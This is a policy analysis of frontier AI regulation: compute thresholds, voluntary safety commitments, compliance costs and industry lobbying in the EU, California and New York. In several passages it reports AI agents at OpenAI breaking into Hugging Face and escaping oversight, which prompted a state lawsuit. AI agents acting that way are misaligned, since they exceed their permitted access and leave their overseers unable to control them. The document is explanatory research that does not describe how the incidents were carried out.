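As Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023, a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. Distilling small models from large ones has the same effect, but more quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

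OpenAI gave critics their best example in September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before answering and usually does better with more time, and o1-mini, which was far smaller but beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both fields. Epoch AI thinks training the mini models probably took fewer than 10^25 operations, which would put them below even the European threshold.

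Heim and Koessler had expected any weakening of the link between training and risk to be gradual. They had also recommended leaving out training after the main run, partly because it usually took only about 1% as much computation. By July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that this later training made up 10 to 20% of the total. The Commission's rules count it, but they still leave out the computation a model uses to answer questions.

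That omission can be large. Ansari gives the illustration of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the two kinds of computation on a logarithmic scale:

score = a × log(training computation) + b × log(computation used to answer)

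If a and b were equal, using 100 times as much computation on an answer would make up for 100 times less training, which is Ansari's case. But a legislator could hardly base a threshold on this score, because nobody knows the right weights for every task, and a customer can buy more reasoning time after the developer has reported its figure.

Caputo (2025) also argues that regulators get less warning if progress comes from something other than ever larger training runs. While progress depended on those runs, regulators could watch for companies assembling the chips and predict roughly what sort of model would follow.

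More training doesn't guarantee a better model either. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

The critics have shown that computation is a poor way to rank models, but not that it fails to identify the leading developers. According to Epoch AI, o1 and o3 were probably built on a base model trained with more than 10^25 operations, so the EU's test would cover the full-size models but not their smaller versions. The company that made both would already be under supervision, however. The gap is more serious when a different company makes the small model. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models had been on average four months behind the closed ones in general ability, so an ability that first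 appears at a supervised company may soon be available from an unsupervised one.

It isn't clear whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers need less computation to reach the same ability. But chips are also getting cheaper, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, which brings smaller companies over a fixed threshold. The choice depends on the law's purpose. A legislator worried about a known danger, such as help with a cyberattack, should lower the threshold as smaller models become capable of it, while one who wants early warning of unknown abilities should raise it to keep pace with the most advanced models.

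### Measuring something else

Legislators have tried or considered several other tests, often in combination.

| Test | Used or proposed in | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | SB 1047; the RAISE Act as passed | Spares cheap projects as chips improve | A fixed dollar limit exempts ever larger models |
| Company revenue | SB 53; the amended RAISE Act | Companies already report it | Spares rich start-ups with few sales |
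| Company spending on AI | The FRONTIER Act; Ball and Ramakrishnan | Covers unreleased models too | Misses dangerous models that were cheap to make |
| Number of users | The Commission's power to designate models | Reflects how far a fault could spread | Unknown before release |
| Tests of ability | The Commission's power to designate models; Altman's 2023 testimony | Comes closest to measuring danger | Results come late, and experts dispute them |

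Tests of ability are the obvious replacement, since they would catch a small model that can do what a large one can. But a company would have to train the model first, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that abilities are hardest to assess during training. Experts also disagree about which results should cause alarm. Heim and Koessler therefore place these tests second, after the compute filter. A developer could also lower its score on a test without making the model much less capable.

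Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies instead of basing coverage on a feature of the model. The law might cover companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computation exceeds a set amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their risky products change faster than rules for each product could. A regulator would then examine a developer's whole operation, including how it guards its research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. The regulator would not have to decide whether a failed training run counts towards a total, or how to classify a model that keeps learning after release.

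The July incident fits this approach well. Agents running two different models took part and communicated through infrastructure that many projects shared. One team's observations did not reach the managers who needed them. These were faults in how OpenAI ran its research, and a rule written for one model could easily have missed them.

The weakness of regulating companies is that it can miss a cheap but dangerous model from a small developer, the same gap that Newsom criticized in SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to the most sophisticated systems and don't claim that it should be the only way to regulate AI. The FRONTIER Act combines regulation of companies with regulation of models.

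Another proposal would have developers regulate themselves under government supervision, as American stockbrokers do through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The law and security publication Lawfare reported in 2026 that executive branch officials were considering such a body for AI. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, and developers could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The body could bring in expertise that agencies lack, but the worry raised about licensing in 2023, that companies would capture the regulator, applies even more when the companies run it.

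A fairly simple study could settle much of the argument over computation thresholds. Evaluators would run the same tests of dangerous abilities on models above and below the threshold, give each model generous reasoning time, and count the dangerous ones below the threshold. If they found almost none, the threshold would be a sound first filter, even if many harmless models lay above it. If they found many, made by companies the law does not cover, neither the present thresholds nor a spending test would be enough. The Commission is well placed to run this study because it can obtain both the computation figures and access to the models.

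## Do voluntary promises suffice, and what do binding duties cost?

Even a law that covers the right models would be unnecessary if developers took the same precautions without it, and it could do harm if those precautions cost too much. Opponents of binding duties have argued both points since 2023, often without figures. Researchers have since scored how well companies kept their promises, and several groups have estimated what particular bills would cost.

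### What the companies promised

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the eight commitments that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to look for dangers in their models, partly with outside testers, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased parameters from theft, and reward outsiders who found weaknesses. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, publish descriptions of their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

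The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. But the commitments covered only future models, so they did not apply to GPT-4, which people were already using in 2023. The July version applied to models more powerful than any on the market, and the September version to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

Sixteen companies initially signed the Seoul commitments on severe AI risks in May 2024, and the total later reached twenty. Each company promised to set a limit in advance on the risks it would tolerate and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below that limit. If it couldn't, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Taken literally, this goes further than SB 53, which doesn't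 forbid anyone to release a dangerous model. But each company set its own limit, and nobody could force it to comply.

### How well they kept their promises

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The worst results were on protecting parameters from theft, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this average, but that is too high to fit its own scores for each company.)

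A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves. Some points were also easy to get, since companies that made no images or sound got full marks for labelling them. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three quarters of them. They blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

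The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't measure how much the companies changed because of their promises. A high score also doesn't mean that a company is safe. OpenAI had the best record of public evidence in 2024, and in 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a document. By late 2025, eight of the twenty had not done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

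Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this was a hard test for a young industry. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among its competitors on every criterion. Most companies could therefore have improved a great deal by using practices that others had already adopted.

The frameworks were weakest on the promises that would have constrained companies most. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let all of them lower their standards together. Some had also revised their frameworks to promise less, without a clear justification.

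### Promises as drafts of the law

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point out that the promises created practices that legislators later made compulsory. In September 2024 only four companies had published safety frameworks, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Fifteen months later twelve had, and both the EU code of practice and SB 53 had made such frameworks part of their rules. The code's drafters had real examples to work from, which legislators writing the same rules in early 2023 would have lacked. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the code's third draft with what leading companies were already doing or had promised to do.

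Some of those companies may have been preparing for the law, since the AI Act entered into force a few months after the Seoul summit. But Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, before the EU had agreed on any duties for models. Voluntary practice therefore deserves some of the credit for the later laws. This supports letting companies experiment before legislators act, though it doesn't show that legislators should never act.

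Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. Anthropic had pledged in its framework to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that pauses alone loses money and influence, and a less careful rival may build the dangerous model anyway. Every developer can reason this way, so a promise to pause is least reliable when several companies are closely matched. SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic's change, because it lets companies loosen their frameworks if they publish their reasons.

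On 29 September 2026 the White House returned to voluntary promises. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it had no legal force. The auditors are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which assigned nobody to check whether companies kept them, but a company could still dismiss its auditor or ignore the findings without breaking the law.

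### What Parliament's draft would have cost

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University measured how far ten developers were from meeting the European Parliament's draft duties for foundation models, before anyone had estimated what those duties would cost. *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* scored each developer from 0 to 4 on 12 requirements, for a maximum of 48. The open model BLOOM came first with 36, while Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21, according to Tech Brew (2023). Anthropic and Aleph Alpha scored below 12.

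Open developers scored well on describing their data and computation, while closed developers scored well on controlling how people used their models. A company that matched the better of OpenAI and BLOOM's developers on every requirement would have scored 42, so Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible. But they tested only what outsiders could check, and they admitted that the 12 requirements left out some of the most demanding ones.

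The 150 European companies that objected to the draft in June 2023 predicted "disproportionate compliance costs", as Corporate Europe Observatory quotes them, but gave no figure. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gave one that December. The group wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, so it had a reason to find low costs, but it published its assumptions, which included five extra employees working on each model for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, and a second outside evaluation after the model failed the first.

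| Cost of complying with Article 28b | Model trained with 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside tests | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1.4 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €2 billion |
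| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.07% |

Compliance falls as a share of investment because a tenfold increase in computation raises the cost of chips and energy about tenfold, but the cost of compliance by less than half. But the percentages understate the burden on a newcomer. The investment figures include buying all the chips outright and spending €41 million a year on staff, whatever the size of the model. The Future Society derived the staff figure from OpenAI's accounts, and a company with twenty employees, like Mistral in 2023, spends far less. The estimate also assumes the developer already has its own team of testers.

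*Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) illustrates the newcomers' complaint about fixed costs with two hypothetical companies, one with ten times the revenue of the other. When the fixed cost of compliance rises from 200,000 to 600,000 a year, total compliance costs go from 15% to 35% of the small company's revenue, but only from 6% to 8% of the large one's.

#### Two developers under the same rules

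Suppose a frontier developer spends €300 million on training a model. This matches *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which uses a consultancy's estimate to put the cost of 2026 training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Complying with Article 28b would add less than 0.5% to the developer's training costs, even at €1.4 million, the highest total in the table.

Article 28b would also have covered a small developer with a total budget of €5 million that wanted to publish a modest language model. The Future Society didn't estimate costs for models below 10^24 operations, but even its lowest total, €824,000, is more than 16% of that budget. If European salaries are half those in San Francisco, the total falls to about €642,000, which is still about 13%. The executives who signed the letter could therefore be right about this company while The Future Society was right about OpenAI.

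Under the final AI Act, the small developer no longer has to arrange outside tests or run a quality management system. It must still document its model, and The Future Society cites a Commission estimate of €20,000 to €30,000 for documenting a high-risk system. The higher figure is 0.6% of the small developer's budget. A copyright policy and a summary of the training data would add to the cost, but probably not enough to put the company out of business.

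Mistral was somewhere in between. The estimated cost of €981,000 for a model at the EU's threshold is just under 1% of the €105 million Mistral first raised. Such a sum seems very unlikely to have stopped it from catching up.

Compliance costs will probably keep shrinking as a share of a frontier developer's spending, because training is getting more expensive. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On that trend, the biggest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

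None of these estimates includes the cost of delay, which could easily be larger. If the frontier developer pays 10% a year for its capital, holding back a €300 million model for one month costs €2.5 million, before counting lost sales. Delay is a stronger objection to licensing than the price of the paperwork. It applies less to the AI Act and SB 53, which don't make developers wait for approval, though a developer may still delay a release to finish the required tests.

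### The American estimates

The US Commerce Department expected its proposed 2024 reporting rule to take a company 333 hours of work. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used three language models to make the same estimate and got 280, 380 and 1,140 hours.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used this method on the RAISE Act, which still required outside audits in the version he described. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. He took this wide range as a sign that the law would be unpredictable. It may equally mean that the method is unreliable, since a language model's answer isn't a record of what any company has spent.

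Even the highest estimate is small for the companies concerned. At $200 an hour, 2,810 hours cost $562,000, or about 0.6% of the $100 million a developer had to spend on computation before the RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, would apply. Rinehart has a better argument when he asks whether the records and audits would prevent any harm, because if they would not, even a small expense is wasted.

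CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that the federal government would gain $600 billion by 2035 from preempting state AI laws, the largest figure in the American debate. Of that, about $39 billion would come from cheaper government contracts. CCIA starts from its own finding that AI makes workers who use it 15% more productive, assumes that preemption would increase the use of AI by 20%, and concludes that contractors would become 3% more productive and cut their prices accordingly.

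The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts from an estimate by Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It then calculates the tax on this growth and credits all of it to preemption. That would be right only if AI added nothing to the economy while state laws remained. In its calculation for government contracts, CCIA instead assumes that contractors already use AI and that preemption only makes them use it more. If the use of AI, and the growth it brings, were 20% higher with preemption than without, preemption would account for a sixth of the $561 billion, or about $94 billion.

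The 20% is a guess, and another version of the estimate, also by CCIA's economist Trevor Wagener, put the total gain at no more than $269 billion. Neither total accounts for any harm that state laws might prevent. Both cover state AI laws of every kind, so they are very weak evidence of the cost of the few that bind frontier developers. A second state's law probably adds only a modest cost for such a developer, because the differences between California's and New York's laws listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) are mostly about reporting, registration and enforcement.

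### Since the duties began

The EU's duties for model developers have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. That is too short a time to measure their effect on safety or innovation with any confidence, but some of the predictions can be compared with events.

Some predicted that developers would keep their models out of Europe. In July 2024, before the duties existed, Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Axios reported that Meta's difficulty was with data protection law, which limited how it could train models on Europeans' posts. A company can therefore blame European regulation in general when the AI Act has little to do with its decision.

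There is little public evidence that developers have withheld models because of the duties that began in August 2025. Comparing release dates in the EU and the United Kingdom would help test this, because the UK has similar data protection law but no duties for frontier developers. If models were regularly released months later in the EU, the AI Act would be a plausible cause, though the EU's competition rules for large platforms could be another.

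Investors are still putting money into California. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), an August report found that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Investment might have been higher without SB 53, but a law with a maximum fine of $1 million was unlikely to have much effect on investment of this size.

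It is also too early to say whether the laws have improved companies' safety frameworks. The December 2025 scores, taken just before SB 53 took effect, provide a baseline. If a repeat of the scoring found that frameworks had improved mainly on subjects the law requires them to cover, the law would be the likely reason. Stelling and colleagues also point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. A court will probably have to decide.

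#### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. He alleges that the company tested models without adequate safeguards or oversight, though it knew they were dangerous, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the break-in one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the incident openly and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified.

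Press reports cite public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law as the basis of the suit and do not mention SB 53. These older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A victory for Bonta would support opponents of frontier laws, who have long said that existing law already covers serious misconduct, while a defeat would strengthen the case for specific duties on how companies test their models.

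The suit may also change the legal effect of voluntary promises. Bonta says OpenAI's public safety assurances were deceptive. If a court agrees, a company that breaks its safety promises could be liable for misleading the public, even where no AI law requires the promised precautions. Companies might then take more care to keep their promises, or make fewer of them.

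## How far did lobbying change the rules?

Companies lobbied on almost every law described so far, and several of the texts then moved towards what they had asked for. This does not prove that the lobbying worked, though campaigners often say it does. Legislators may do what a company wants for other reasons, perhaps because they hope to build a national AI industry or because the company is right that a rule is badly written. Companies could therefore have had far more access than their critics, and got much of what they asked for, without the access making the difference. Showing that it did requires evidence that the text would otherwise have been different.

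### Meetings in Brussels

The best-known figures on access come from Corporate Europe Observatory. In the part of 2023 it covered, senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI: 84 with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil-society groups and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with industry. Industry's share was 67%, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022.

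Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group, but it explained how it counted meetings in Parliament. It used entries that Parltrack, a website that collects parliamentary data, had copied by 12 October 2023, and counted a meeting if its description mentioned AI in any language. The count includes only meetings that members disclosed, and it gives a short courtesy call the same weight as a long negotiation. The "industry" category also combines companies that wanted opposite things, since a duty that OpenAI avoided might fall on the firms using its models.

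Corporate Europe Observatory later put industry's share of senior Commission meetings at 78% for the whole of 2023, compared with 87% in its first count. Unless it had changed its method, the share was below 78% in the last part of the year, when France, Germany and Italy almost stopped the law. The counts are good evidence that industry had more access to the Commission, but they exclude what may have been the most important meetings, those with national ministers, such as Aleph Alpha's 12 in Germany.

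The timing of the meetings is also weak evidence that lobbying changed the rules. Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings in March 2023, the busiest month, when their lead negotiators proposed classifying systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Parliament later dropped the proposal. Lobbying may have caused that decision, but the proposal also gave companies a reason to ask for meetings.

Campaigners' claims about what caused the rules to change need more caution than their counts of lobbying activity. *Innovation or irrelevance*, published by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, bases its account of the AI Act largely on an interview with Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, so it is not independent confirmation. It also describes self-regulation through codes of conduct as "the version that prevailed" in December 2023, although the Act contains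 binding duties and fines. In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Vranken wrote that the companies had privately resisted "any form of regulation of foundation models", but his organisation had obtained the October paper in which Microsoft asked for rules on the most capable models.

### Lobbyists in Washington and Sacramento

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counted 3,570 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 in 2022. Tanglis and O'Grady wrote the report for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter regulation. Their count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles even once. Many of these lobbyists worked for hospitals, retailers and other companies that don't train frontier models.

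A lobbyist with five clients counts once in that total. Counting each lobbyist once per client gives 6,110 for 2025, with companies and their trade groups accounting for 82%. This difference probably explains why Public Citizen's *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations* put the 2023 figure at more than 3,400 lobbyists, while the newer report puts it at 2,210. Some of the growth also comes from relabeling. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology lobbying group Chamber of Progress, said that anyone who had lobbied on tech policy had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts*.

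Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Meta spent $26.3 million that year on lobbying of all kinds, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The frontier developers Anthropic and OpenAI initially spent much less. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 to $1.6 million and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Both companies set records the following quarter, spending $1.97 million and $1.2 million respectively, according to Quartz (2026).

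These sums don't measure opposition to regulation. Anthropic outspent OpenAI, but it had endorsed SB 53 and went on to support Illinois's audit law. Congress's failure to act doesn't prove that the money worked either, because most bills fail even without much lobbying against them, and the preemption law that many companies wanted failed too. Still, ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that lawmakers and lobbyists said the industry's campaign had succeeded because no AI legislation was moving.

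Public lobbying records are less detailed in Sacramento. Companies that lobby in California report their total spending and the bills they worked on, but not the amount for each bill, so their filings can't be used to work out what they spent against SB 1047. A list of the lobbyists involved would be similarly limited, because most also worked on other bills. Trade group membership is also weak evidence that a company opposed the bill, because a member may disagree with its association, as Transformer cautioned when it listed the bill's opponents.

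### What they asked for and what they got

The table compares dated requests with what happened. Most of the European requests come from documents that Corporate Europe Observatory and Perrigo obtained through freedom-of-information laws. A request counts as partly met if the rules moved towards it but kept a substantial part of what the company or government had opposed.

| Date | Who asked | Request | What happened | Result |
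|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | OpenAI | Don't classify general-purpose AI as high-risk by default | The AI Act has separate duties for models | Met |
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Regulate applications, not the technology | The Act regulates both | Refused |
| September 2023 | Google | Cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses | The Act covers all general-purpose models, whatever their use | Refused |
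| Trilogues, 2023 | Google and Microsoft | Drop the disclosure of copyrighted training material | Developers must publish a summary of the training content | Refused |
| Trilogues, 2023 | Microsoft | Delete the references to independent experts | The Act doesn't require outside evaluators, but the 2025 code usually does | Partly met |
| 13 October 2023 | Microsoft | Cover only the most capable models | These have the heaviest duties, but all models have some | Partly met |
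| October 2023 | Google | Reject the tier for advanced models | The Act has such a tier | Refused |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy | No sanctions at first | The Act includes fines | Refused |
| July 2024 | Anthropic | No penalties under SB 1047 before harm occurs | Fines require harm or an imminent threat, but courts can still order a company to stop | Partly met |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Leave frontier models to the federal government | Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 a year later | Partly met |
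| Before March 2025 | Google and Microsoft | Make discrimination an optional risk in the EU code | The third draft did so | Met |
| June 2025 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | Keep the ten-year ban on state AI laws | The Senate removed it | Refused |
| July 2025 | More than 45 business leaders | Delay the AI Act's duties by two years | The EU delayed the high-risk rules but not the duties for models | Partly met |

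Two of the 13 requests succeeded, five partly succeeded, and six failed. These figures may not represent lobbying in general, because campaigners and journalists chose which papers to seek and publish. Companies also ask for more than they expect to get, and a refused request may still have softened the final rule. For example, the three governments failed to keep fines out of the Act, but the Commission could not fine developers until their duties had been binding for a year.

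A company can also look influential by asking for what legislators were about to do anyway. When Microsoft made its request on 13 October 2023, the negotiators were already discussing tiers in private. A European technology expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that Microsoft's lobbyists "detect everything". If so, Microsoft may have known about those discussions, which would make its request weaker evidence of influence.

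### Other explanations

**Industrial policy** explains much of the French and German governments' positions, and it is hard to separate from lobbying. Both governments wanted national AI companies before those companies had asked for much. But a government can want a national AI industry without opposing all legal duties for models, and Aleph Alpha itself accepted some in October 2023. In its private papers, the company asked to have no such duties. Those papers may therefore have given German ministers a specific position on the rules, in addition to their general wish for a national industry.

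**The US government** pressed for some of the same changes as the companies. In August 2023 it sent the Europeans suggested edits, including one that would require the experts checking foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent. Microsoft wanted to remove the references to such experts, and the final Act doesn't require outside evaluators. Either or both may have caused the change. American officials may also have been repeating what companies had told them, in which case the companies were lobbying the EU both directly and through the US government. In 2025 US tariff threats gave the Commission a further reason to be lenient with American developers.

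Independent criticism sometimes explains a change better than lobbying does. OpenAI was right in 2022 that the Council's draft rewarded developers for not looking for misuse, and an impartial expert could have made the same point. But experts often opposed what companies wanted. During the trilogues, the negotiators considered letting companies assess for themselves whether their systems were exempt from the high-risk rules. The Parliament's own legal service warned that this gave companies too much freedom, and over a hundred civil-society organisations objected, but the negotiators agreed to it in principle in late October 2023. Expert criticism can't explain that decision, though national governments had wanted exemptions of their own since 2022.

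Ordinary bargaining would have produced something like the final AI Act even without corporate lobbying. Parliament wanted substantial duties for every foundation model, and three large countries wanted almost none in the law. Light duties for most models and heavier ones for a few were an obvious compromise. Lobbyists may still have influenced the governments' starting positions, which matter more in a negotiation than a late change of wording.

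Changes of government account for some of the biggest reversals. President Trump revoked the federal reporting duty on his first day back in office, and Canada's bill died when Parliament was prorogued. Lobbying isn't needed to explain either event, though lobbyists can influence what a new administration does next.

### Influence and capture

Critics often describe industry's influence on AI law as regulatory capture, a term with several meanings. The economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 about established companies using regulation to keep out competitors, which critics of licensing feared in 2023. Ernesto Dal Bó's broader definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process "through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, almost every successful lobbying campaign is capture, including one by authors for stricter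 copyright rules.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, sets a stricter test for regulatory capture. The policy must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry's influence on policymakers. By this test, removing the perjury clause from SB 1047 was probably influence without capture, because the clause would have done little for safety. Taking discrimination off the EU code's compulsory list could be capture if it leaves people less protected. But people disagree about what the public interest requires. When Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation was for, they got 14 different answers.

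In January and February 2024, Wei, then a fellow at the research organisation RAND, conducted 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, the experts said that industry exerted influence through agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and the funding and promotion of academics in 10. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

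Most also thought that industry had not captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about its level of influence. That finding is now old, and the United States had few binding rules to capture in early 2024. The finding that agenda-setting was prominent is more useful, because it suggests that a table of requests misses some of the most important influence. SOMO counts 37 of the 56 experts who advised the Commission from 2018 as representing the technology industry, and believes they steered the Commission towards a law modelled on product safety. If so, companies influenced the AI Act years before anyone proposed an amendment. However, the Commission had used product-safety law for decades and might have chosen that model without their advice.

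*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched 100 articles about the AI Act trilogues and three international summits for 27 patterns of corporate capture, and identified 249 apparent cases. Arguments such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common, but someone can make that argument sincerely, and it is sometimes true. The count is good evidence of what companies and their allies argued, but it doesn't show that the arguments changed a law.

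Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, all of whom could press an AI agency to protect them. However, none of these groups had anything like Google's access on AI in Brussels.

### Does industry's expertise improve the law?

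Companies defend their lobbying as help that legislators need. OpenAI told TIME that it had commented on the AI Act because policymakers asked it to. The defence is partly right, since a developer knows more than any outsider about how its models work. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation desirable for this reason. The drafters of the EU code would have made worse rules on internal risk reports if companies hadn't explained how their lawyers would react. But companies can also use their knowledge selectively. One former congressional staffer described witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange who mixed real expertise with claims that suited their employer.

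Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this defence in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from US federal agencies, and identified the sources each comment cited. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others. Universities, government bodies and civil-society groups cited significantly more research and law. They therefore found little support for the idea that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material, at least in public comments.

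Their result also casts some doubt on the claims of companies that present themselves as the main source of expertise. But a company can describe its own tests without citing anyone, and it may keep its best information for private meetings. An agency that cites a comment hasn't necessarily followed it. Tran and colleagues mention a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

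Companies also influence policy by funding outside experts. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft support, told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without their money. That may well be true, since a company that wants friendly research can fund people who already agree with it. Legislators then hear that view more often than they otherwise would.

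### The best evidence of cause

California provides the strongest cases because its legislature recorded some of its reasons. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, legislators dropped the independent audits and cut the fines to address opponents' concerns. The amendments to SB 1047 are nearly as convincing. Anthropic asked in writing for specific changes, including a $10 million threshold for fine-tuned models, and the amended bill included that figure within weeks. Lobbying almost certainly changed the text of both bills, but that does not establish whether the public lost by it.

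The next strongest evidence that lobbying worked is the German government's position in November 2023, which closely matched what Aleph Alpha had privately asked for. Lobbying may also explain why discrimination was removed from the code's compulsory list, since the removal followed identically worded requests from Google and Microsoft. But industrial policy could plausibly explain Germany's position instead, and a narrow reading of the Act could explain the change to the code.

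The evidence that lobbying led to Newsom's veto is much weaker. The companies got the veto they wanted, but his stated reasons only partly matched theirs, and he signed another law a year later.

Several records could settle the doubtful cases:

- **Germany and France:** drafts of each government's position from before and after its meetings with Aleph Alpha or Mistral. If Berlin already opposed rules for models before it heard from Aleph Alpha, the company probably changed little.
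- **The EU code:** the minutes of the developers' workshops and the drafters' own notes on discrimination. These would show whether the legal argument or the companies' request came first.
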